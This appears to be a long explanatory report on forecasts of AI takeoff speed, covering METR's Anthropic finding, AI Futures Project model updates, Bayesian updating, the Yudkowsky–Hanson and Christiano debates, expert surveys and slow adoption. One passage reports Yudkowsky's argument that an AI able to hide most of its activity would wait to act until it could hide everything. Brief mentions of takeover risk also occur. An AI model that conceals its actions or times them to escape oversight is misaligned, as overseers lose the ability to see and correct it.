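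By August the AI Futures Project had become unhappy with relying on time horizons alone. It added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, now its favourite, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, so the simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

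The forecast depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current uplift was 1.04, the bottom of the range METR had measured. Starting from that value would require almost nine doublings and delay the automated coder until the spring of 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people had guessed many of the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen values that fitted its existing views. The team also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. AI's contribution to research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were.

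### The November 2026 update

Lifland and colleagues changed their view within days of METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. From METR's estimates, they inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI adds 0.72 to the original pace of 1, for a total of 1.72.

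This surprised even Kokotajlo, the team's most aggressive forecaster. Less than three months earlier, his version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. On this measure, AI was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The team used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
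|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Recent trends in how much of its research Anthropic automates continue | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The extra uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
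| Davidson's simple model | Better software alone is enough to cause an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The original model is right, and AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives an early date only because recent progress has been faster than the historical average. It doesn't assume that AI will speed up its own development any further. The method based on uplift per index point gives December 2027 if staff reports of their own uplift are accurate. It gives July if AI provided no meaningful help a year earlier, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within twelve months. Most of these methods rely on about a year of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

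The filtered model starts with many simulations from the AI Futures Model, each with different random inputs. Suppose that 300 out of 10,000 have AI making progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The forecasters keep only those 300 and look at when they reach a superhuman AI researcher. Half of the simulations that Lifland and colleagues kept reached that stage by February 2027.

This date is earlier than the others because, in the typical simulation that passed the filter, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher by September 2026, and AI kept accelerating its own development. The dates moved later when the team also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, because most simulations that passed the first filter had risen to 1.7 more steeply than that.

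After weighing all the results, every member of the team thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their probabilities for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

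Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI down, although the team is calling for a pause. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond that year. The overall chance that it arrives in 2027 is then 42%.

The chance of a slowdown may be harder to estimate than technical progress. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) notes that most of the technical predictions in an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo came true, while most of the political ones didn't. *AI 2027* has a similar record so far. It predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this in August.

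### How far one report should move a forecast

Bayes's rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The forecaster starts with a prior, the probability before the evidence arrives, and then estimates how likely the evidence would be if the prediction were true and if it were false.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster gives a fast course, in which AI research keeps accelerating, a prior of 30%. A report then finds that a company's pace has doubled. The forecaster thinks such a report would have a 60% chance of appearing on a fast course and a 15% chance on a slow one. The new probability of a fast course is:

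(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.18 / 0.285 ≈ 63%

In 1,000 such cases, 300 would be fast, and 180 of those would produce the report. The other 700 would be slow, and 105 of those would produce it. So 180 of the 285 cases with the report would be fast.

The probability rises so much because the report is four times as likely on a fast course as on a slow one. If the report could easily have other explanations, or if much of the evidence is secret, it might be only twice as likely. For example, if the chance of such a report on a slow course were 30%, the forecaster should end at 46%.

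Counting the same evidence twice has the opposite effect. If the forecaster read a second report based on the same evidence, treated it as independent and applied the same numbers again, the probability would reach 87%. METR's assessment, Cotra's analysis and the AI Futures Project's update all draw heavily on the same data from Anthropic, so together they provide much less evidence than three independent reports would.

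The forecaster must also be willing to lower the forecast. If the report had found no doubling, the same numbers would have required a drop from 30% to 17%. Anyone who would have ignored that result shouldn't raise their forecast to 63% after a report that did find one.

Bayes's rule can also help a forecaster decide whether to keep trusting a model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in a model that gave an event a 4% chance, and 20% confident that some unknown better model would have given it 40%. If the event happens, the forecaster's confidence in the unknown model should rise to 71%. This is a problem for the filtered forecast, which can only select among futures the original model can produce. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong, but their analysis was preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

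### The case that forecasters overreacted

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable doing so after more thought and new evidence.

One objection concerns how much AI speeds up researchers' work. METR had reported informal emoji polls on Slack in which Anthropic staff estimated how much the latest model sped up their work. By October the reported speedup was 12-fold. Tadepalli tests such claims by asking what a company should be willing to give up to keep its AI. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than to lose access to the best AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree.

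The 98% fits a rule in which making researchers seven times as fast is as useful as having 7 × 7 = 49 times as many of them, so a company could lose 48 of every 49 researchers without slowing down. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, the newer AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. This leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Anthropic's researchers may get more from AI than OpenAI's do. But it is harder for researchers to answer carelessly when they are asked what they would give up than when they are asked for a multiple.

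Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's research compute has grown faster than its earlier trend. If it had grown to twice the trend level, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. With the smaller gain from AI included, the total would be about 1.4 times. That is well below METR's central estimate but above 1.3, which METR said wouldn't surprise it.

Google DeepMind's progress is a further reason to doubt that AI's help with research is already decisive. Many observers, including Tadepalli, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better internal models to help with their research. Google DeepMind's public models have since caught up, which should have been hard with weaker internal models if that help were decisive. Tadepalli accepts that a gap probably remains between the companies' internal models.

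Even if METR is right about Anthropic, its evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think AI will then need data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's assessment doesn't address this claim, so it supports the team's date for a superhuman AI researcher much better than it supports the team's 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

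*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but what they expected within six months usually happened within six to eighteen months. If forecasters keep having to revise their dates in the same direction, their earlier revisions were probably too small.

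Mowshowitz thinks the November revisions went in the right direction, but that some people are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also points out that people could have revised their forecasts earlier, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before METR's assessment.

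Tadepalli's objections are good reasons to doubt that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. They are less convincing as a case for returning to the August dates, because even a total acceleration of 1.4-fold would exceed what most forecasters had expected.

### Observations that would favour a fast or slow course

An observation is useful if it is much more likely on one course than on the other. The table lists some that could appear during 2027.

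| What to watch | Would favour a fast course | Would favour a slow course |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall pace | It reaches three or more times the old rate | It stays at about twice the old rate or falls |
| Anthropic's research compute | Figures show that it grew no faster than before, so AI must explain the speed-up | Figures show that it grew much faster than before |
| What researchers would give up to keep the best AI | Most of their colleagues or compute | About a third, as at OpenAI in 2026 |
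| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold | The company meets it early and the pace keeps rising | The company still hasn't met it by the end of the year |
| Who leads Anthropic's research | Claude does by mid-2027 | Claude's share of the work levels off |
| Tasks without clear answers | AI improves on them as fast as on checkable tasks | The gap stays wide or grows |
| Competition between companies | The company with the best internal models pulls ahead | Companies with weaker ones keep catching up |

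The date for Claude leading research comes from Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, which Mowshowitz quotes. If the same trend continues, AI might do almost all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027.

Research taste on tasks without clear answers is the ability to watch. In August the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. A similar result on open-ended research would be much stronger evidence for a fast path to superintelligence. The lack of such a result won't show much by itself, because research-related abilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found.

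Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold that is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. The company wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, as Cotra notes.

As worded, the threshold is harder to interpret than a simple doubling. It compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, so a company could double its average pace and still fall short. But the company can count a doubling that it expects and that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met the threshold. According to Brinsa, it privately thought in August that its estimate of just below two was more likely too high than too low.

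If Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold, the news will be weaker evidence than it sounds. A small rise from just below two to just above it is likely on both a slow and a fast course, so by Bayes's rule it should barely change a forecast. A continued rise to three or four would be much more informative, as would a year in which the company never reached two.

### Common errors

Forecasts often seem to change because people switch between definitions. Tadepalli describes the November update as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, but the 35–65% figure is for top-expert-dominating AI, which is an earlier stage by the AI Futures Project's definitions. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" even more loosely, for AI that can fully automate AI research. Readers who compare only the dates in these statements may misjudge whether they disagree.

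The no-slowdown condition can cause a similar problem. If no superhuman AI researcher has arrived by the end of 2027, the forecasters could blame new regulations or a voluntary pause. They can avoid this by writing down in advance what would count as a substantial slowdown.

Self-reports are especially unreliable as measures of how much AI helps, but they may still show how fast that help is growing. In Anthropic's surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in about seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold. If staff always reported twice the true gain, the true gain would still have grown twelvefold. The growth rate is wrong only if the degree of exaggeration changes, for example because a new model has made staff more excited.

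Forecasters can also easily read too much into a few data points. The November update used estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. A straight line through those two points reaches 2.7 in November 2027. A curve through the same points, in which the amount above 1 keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, reaches 9.6. The two projections give 2.2 and about 3.5 for May 2027, but an estimate as uncertain as METR's, which had a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3, might still be too imprecise to show which is right.

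## Weighing the views that the passage will be fast or slow

People were arguing about the speed of takeoff in 2008, when no AI could hold a proper conversation. Their positions still shape the debate, and evidence has since emerged for and against each of them.

### One machine or a whole economy

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to learn to improve its own design, then go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The chain reaction died out when the pile was slightly smaller, but with one more layer, each generation of neutrons was larger than the last by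 less than a tenth of a per cent, and the reaction grew by itself. This corresponds to r passing 1 in the growth equation.

Hanson expected many systems to improve together. An AI project gets most of its tools and ideas from the rest of the economy, and its discoveries leak out or are sold. To leave everyone else behind, it would have to improve faster than all of them combined, which no firm or country managed even in the Industrial Revolution.

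Hanson based his own forecast on economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. The shift to farming made growth about 280 times as fast, and the shift to industry made it 60 times as fast again. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. So Hanson also expected very fast growth, but spread across the whole economy. However, his forecast rests on only two past changes, and the figures for forager economies are largely guesswork.

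Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the technology behind today's AI. Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains. Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's position less relevant. Yudkowsky's scenario of a lone machine looks unlikely, because the leading models need vast data centres and several companies have them. The recovery of Google DeepMind's public models in 2026 also fits Hanson's view that no project stays far ahead for long. But the feedback METR studied at Anthropic is the kind Yudkowsky described, though it has only doubled the pace so far.

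### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reduces the question to a ratio:

speed of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improvement

He calls the effort optimisation power and the difficulty recalcitrance. Effort includes the work of people and of the AI itself. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort. If AI supplies another 100, improvement becomes twice as fast, and if AI supplies 900, it becomes ten times as fast. But if each improvement has also become ten times as hard, the speed is the same as it was with people alone. The growth equation has the same structure, with E^λ as the effort and A^(β−1) as the difficulty.

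Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Nobody would have time to respond to a fast takeoff, whereas during a slow one governments could pass laws, see how they worked and revise them. A takeoff of one year, which most forecasters now call fast, is moderate on this scale.

The ratio holds almost by definition, so it doesn't favour any of the three cases. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely because effort should surge once AI did most of the work, and because improvement might be fairly easy at that point. For example, an AI that learned to read with real understanding could quickly absorb everything in the world's libraries. But language models took in much of the internet long before they reached human level, so their present performance already includes that gain, and it can't produce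 a sudden jump later.

Another of his reasons, which has held up better, is that if the last missing piece is software, the chips to run huge numbers of copies will already exist. Chan and colleagues, for example, estimate 20 million AI researchers at one company. The usual reply is that so many researchers would soon use up the easy improvements or run short of compute for experiments.

### Why Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast

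Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test based on economic growth in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only by comparison with Yudkowsky's, which would take weeks or hours. Its four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas world output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the fastest, which ended in 1975, took 15. A four-year doubling would be almost four times as fast as that, and a one-year doubling would follow.

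Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse. That AI would already be very valuable, so companies would use it and economic growth would rise. A slow takeoff therefore brings large effects sooner, because weaker AI transforms the economy before superintelligence exists.

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually for years and still barely affect total output, because it starts as a small part of the economy. A reply, evidently by Christiano, tests this with a simple model in which total output is the sum of AI and human output. The table extends the model to several growth rates and ignores growth in human output.

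| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 185% | Slow |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | On the boundary |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Fast |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | Fast |

AI progress is perfectly smooth in every row of the table, but the takeoff counts as fast if AI output more than triples each year. The reply estimated that output was already growing faster than that. It still predicted that the takeoff would slow for several reasons, especially that people and AI produce more together than separately and that investment can't keep rising so quickly. But AI might be concentrated in AI research, where it could have a large effect while still being a small part of the economy.

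Christiano had given a fast takeoff a 30% chance by this test, and the reply raised that to 40–50%, nearly all of it for cases close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to scenarios in which AI seems to jump to superintelligence from nowhere, so even a "fast" takeoff in his sense is usually far slower than Yudkowsky's.

Economic recoveries could also distort the test's result. When Kokotajlo looked for earlier periods in which output doubled without a slower doubling first, one near miss was the three centuries after 1300. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was probably a recovery. A rebound after a war or a pandemic could have the same effect.

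### What chimpanzees suggest about AI

The best-known argument for a sudden jump draws on human evolution. Humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of splitting from them, a short time for evolution, even though the brains of both are built in much the same way. A small change in an AI's design might likewise make it enormously more capable.

Christiano replied that chimpanzees are bad at building technology because evolution wasn't selecting for that ability. Companies do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily.

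When Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to this in 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected humans for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, not for building nuclear power stations. The same brain could nevertheless do nuclear physics. He infers that some small change in design opens up many fields at once. Progress in useful AI could be steady for years before developers reach such a design.

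He also doubts that weaker AI would transform the economy first. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and then wait for trials and approval, so designing one in an hour would make little difference. Growth could stay near its old rate until an AI is strong enough to act without anyone's permission. An AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually, because an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

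Richard Ngo examined the chimpanzee argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and found flaws in Christiano's reply, but he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Mathematics has since provided a partial test. In May 2025 AI could make small improvements on some known results, and sixteen months later it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Weaker systems came first, as Christiano expected, but they had far less than a tenth of the impact. That supports Yudkowsky's view that a moderate gain in ability can have a disproportionate effect. World output has not come close to doubling in four years.

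MIRI still expects a short takeoff. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, argue in *The Problem* that AI tends to spend little time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go and chess programs had each needed about thirty years to get from amateur to champion level, so how long AI spends in the human range depends on where that range is taken to begin. The upper end matters more for takeoff, which favours MIRI's view, though a board game involves far fewer separate skills than a profession.

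### Erdil's move from decades to 2040

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, made the most detailed recent case for a long wait. When Patel interviewed him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, Erdil expected full automation of remote work to take about another thirty years, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner.

Erdil argued that simply extending recent trends to 2027 or 2030 was a mistake. Each major new ability, such as using language or reasoning, had come after a very large increase in compute. Several abilities were still missing, and spending on chips couldn't keep growing so fast for much longer. He and Besiroglu also thought the phrase "intelligence explosion" put too much weight on one input. Nobody calls the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, they said, because it also needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

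Erdil's median forecast for full automation is now 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. That is about fifteen years earlier than his previous forecast, if the two forecasts cover the same work. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the discussion, puts that chance above 50%.

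Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens if the supply of chips and real-world data stays fixed. Erdil sees a 10–20% chance that, within three years, better AI will use those resources so much more efficiently that it fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo accepts that current AI learns inefficiently from data, but expects AIs to fix this soon after they take over the research.

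For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence. Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop, and can control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### Who moved in November 2026, and why

Christiano had been the leading defender of gradual progress since 2018, so his change of view attracted the most attention. He recently joined OpenAI's board but stresses that he speaks as a private citizen. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He based this estimate on hundreds of mathematical results from AI in about a month and on METR's finding at Anthropic, according to *OpenAI board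 member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

Christiano's account of how superintelligence would arrive has changed much less than the date. In it, AI takes over more of AI development, which increases the amount and quality of research labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. The new date fits badly with a slow takeoff as Christiano defines it, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a year soon afterwards, there would have been no time for the four-year doubling. The takeoff could still count as slow if the economy took several years to respond.

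Patel moved almost as far. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but in November he wrote that he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind because of AI's results in mathematics, since he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is best at. Ord had objected that AI can prove things but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Mathematicians also want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a method works. Testing thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be worth more to the company than to a mathematics department.

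*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses the objection that someone has to choose what to measure before AI can improve it. Patel suggests several measures that AI would find hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also reports that a study he funded compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. The study covered public data for a model's main training, so it is weaker evidence about the specialised material that companies pay experts to write for later stages of training.

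Others moved in the same direction. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström now thinks enormous changes may be months away, and *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) cites Christiano's interview as a further reason. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Unless there is a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

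These changes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent changes would be. Christiano, Patel, and Lifland and colleagues all rely partly on METR's assessment, and Häggström relies partly on Christiano.

### Who remains sceptical

The sceptics mostly agree that AI is improving fast and already helps with research, but they doubt that this will lead to superintelligence within a few years.

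In September the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself (Naam, 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 9% against a threshold of 15%, imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Their 9% relies on engineers' self-reports, while Naam puts more weight on OpenAI's internal data. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. The economist Noah Smith, whose blog published Naam's piece, thinks the dispute may matter little in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion.

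In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026), who trains language models, distinguishes engineering from research. He expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. This would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, progress will be limited by a shortage of good ideas, and we can infer little from AI's gains in programming about how fast it can produce them.

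*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) offers some direct evidence on this, from an experiment that used unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference. Researchers gave AI agents the question behind each paper, and the people who wrote the papers graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they failed badly at the research itself. They responded poorly to feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously failed. This is a more realistic test of research than most benchmarks, but it doesn't show how fast agents are improving at such work. Patel's argument also implies that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it got good at choosing questions.

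Patel used to hold a view similar to the one Tadepalli describes, that a shortage of data from other fields would delay superintelligence. He argued that AI would have to learn on the job, across the whole economy, before it could become generally superintelligent. He still thinks current models learn poorly from experience, but now expects AI researchers to solve that problem.

Several well-informed people, including Davidson, hold views between the two sides. Chan and colleagues take a similar position, and their group includes the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they warn that a year's advances could happen in weeks, but consider this far from certain.

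### What surveys of experts find

Surveys cover more people than these debates do, but few include a question about the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Vincent Müller and Bostrom included one in a survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, including the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

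AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, asked a similar question of researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences. About a fifth of those invited took part in 2016 (352 researchers), and 738 took part in 2022. Both the starting point and the end point were harder to reach than Müller and Bostrom's. AI first had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then had to be vastly better than people at all professions.

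| Survey and question | Median chance within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all 170: AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, the 29 most-cited researchers who replied | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016: AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016: AI makes technological progress dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |

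In 2022 the thirty-year figure for vastly better AI was 60%. On these answers, most researchers expected a slow takeoff and saw only about a one in ten chance of anything like the one-year takeoff that the AI Futures Project forecasts. But the surveys predate the latest evidence, and skill at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The surveys also asked about two and thirty years, which leaves out most of the range that people now argue about. Someone certain that takeoff would last five years would have answered 0% for two years and 100% for thirty.

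Researchers' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave an 80% chance that AI would make technological progress dramatically faster within thirty years of reaching human level. Another question presented the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Only about half of the respondents thought this argument had at least an even chance of being broadly right. The shorter period may explain much of the difference, but people may also be warier of a named theory than of a general prediction.

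The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began regularly surveying a panel of 339 experts in 2025. In the first results, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance to one in which it remains a useful assistant. These forecasts are about what AI can do by 2030, so we can't tell from them whether an expert expects a short takeoff or just an early start.

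The institute also worked with METR on a small pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025). In it, 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace.

The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement came from the superforecasters' doubt that AI would reach that level. Supposing that AI succeeded on day-long projects made little difference, since many of them already expected that by 2027.

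The two groups differed much more about the consequences. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would imply AGI, while the superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects. With so few participants, one or two people could shift a median considerably. METR's later finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the main question either, because a positive answer requires progress to stay three times as fast for two years as it was in an earlier period.

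### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Much of the gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and Erdil's could come from moderate disagreements about three predictions: that AI will take over all of AI research by 2029, that progress will then keep accelerating without many more chips, and that the resulting AI will also become good at work where feedback is slow or unclear. Giving each prediction an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones come true, implies a 51% chance of superintelligence by about 2029, while giving each 60% implies 22%. Neither of them calculated his forecast this way, but the results are close to what they said.

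The first two facts concern AI companies, which can measure research taste and divide up their compute to see how much extra labour helps. The third is harder to study in advance. An AI might learn medicine or management quickly once it could learn as efficiently as a person, or it might still have to wait years to see the results of its decisions. Data from AI companies are of little use for determining which is true.

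Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether a small change in design can give AI new abilities in many fields at once. The answer affects how much warning people would get more than it affects when superintelligence arrives. If no small change can do this, nearly superhuman AI should be visible and widely used for some time before superintelligence. If one can, today's steady trends in AI progress are little reassurance about the next model.

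Hanson asked whether one project can keep its advances to itself, which depends partly on security. According to Constantin, Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. While such theft remains possible, a breakthrough at one company could reach its rivals within months. A company that secured its research and used its best models only internally would have a better chance of pulling away from the rest.

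## Estimating how soon the wider world changes

If a company built superintelligence, most people might notice little difference for a while. Discoveries made inside a computer can follow one another as fast as the chips allow, but hospitals, factories and governments change more slowly. Forecasters disagree about whether those changes would take years or decades.

*Lab vs. Life* illustrates the difference with two AI systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed only about three hours of training to play chess better than any human ever had, because it learned by playing against itself. Waymo's driverless cars have been in development for about twenty years, because engineers had to test each stage on real roads. By November 2026 the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but Waymo had just paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the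 second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to have profound effects. But they think those effects will take decades, even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly.

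They divide the path from a new ability to a changed society into four stages. The table follows the version in Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
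| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Legal work shows how the limits add up. AI passed the bar exam years ago, but a lawyer's daily work is different from an exam. A useful product also has to avoid inventing court cases. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and a firm that charges by the hour may need a new way to charge. Factories went through something similar with electricity. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged whole factories around many small motors.

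Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows invention, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use. This doesn't hold in every field, since AI's recent gains in mathematics came largely from automatic checking, which doesn't depend on customers using the product.

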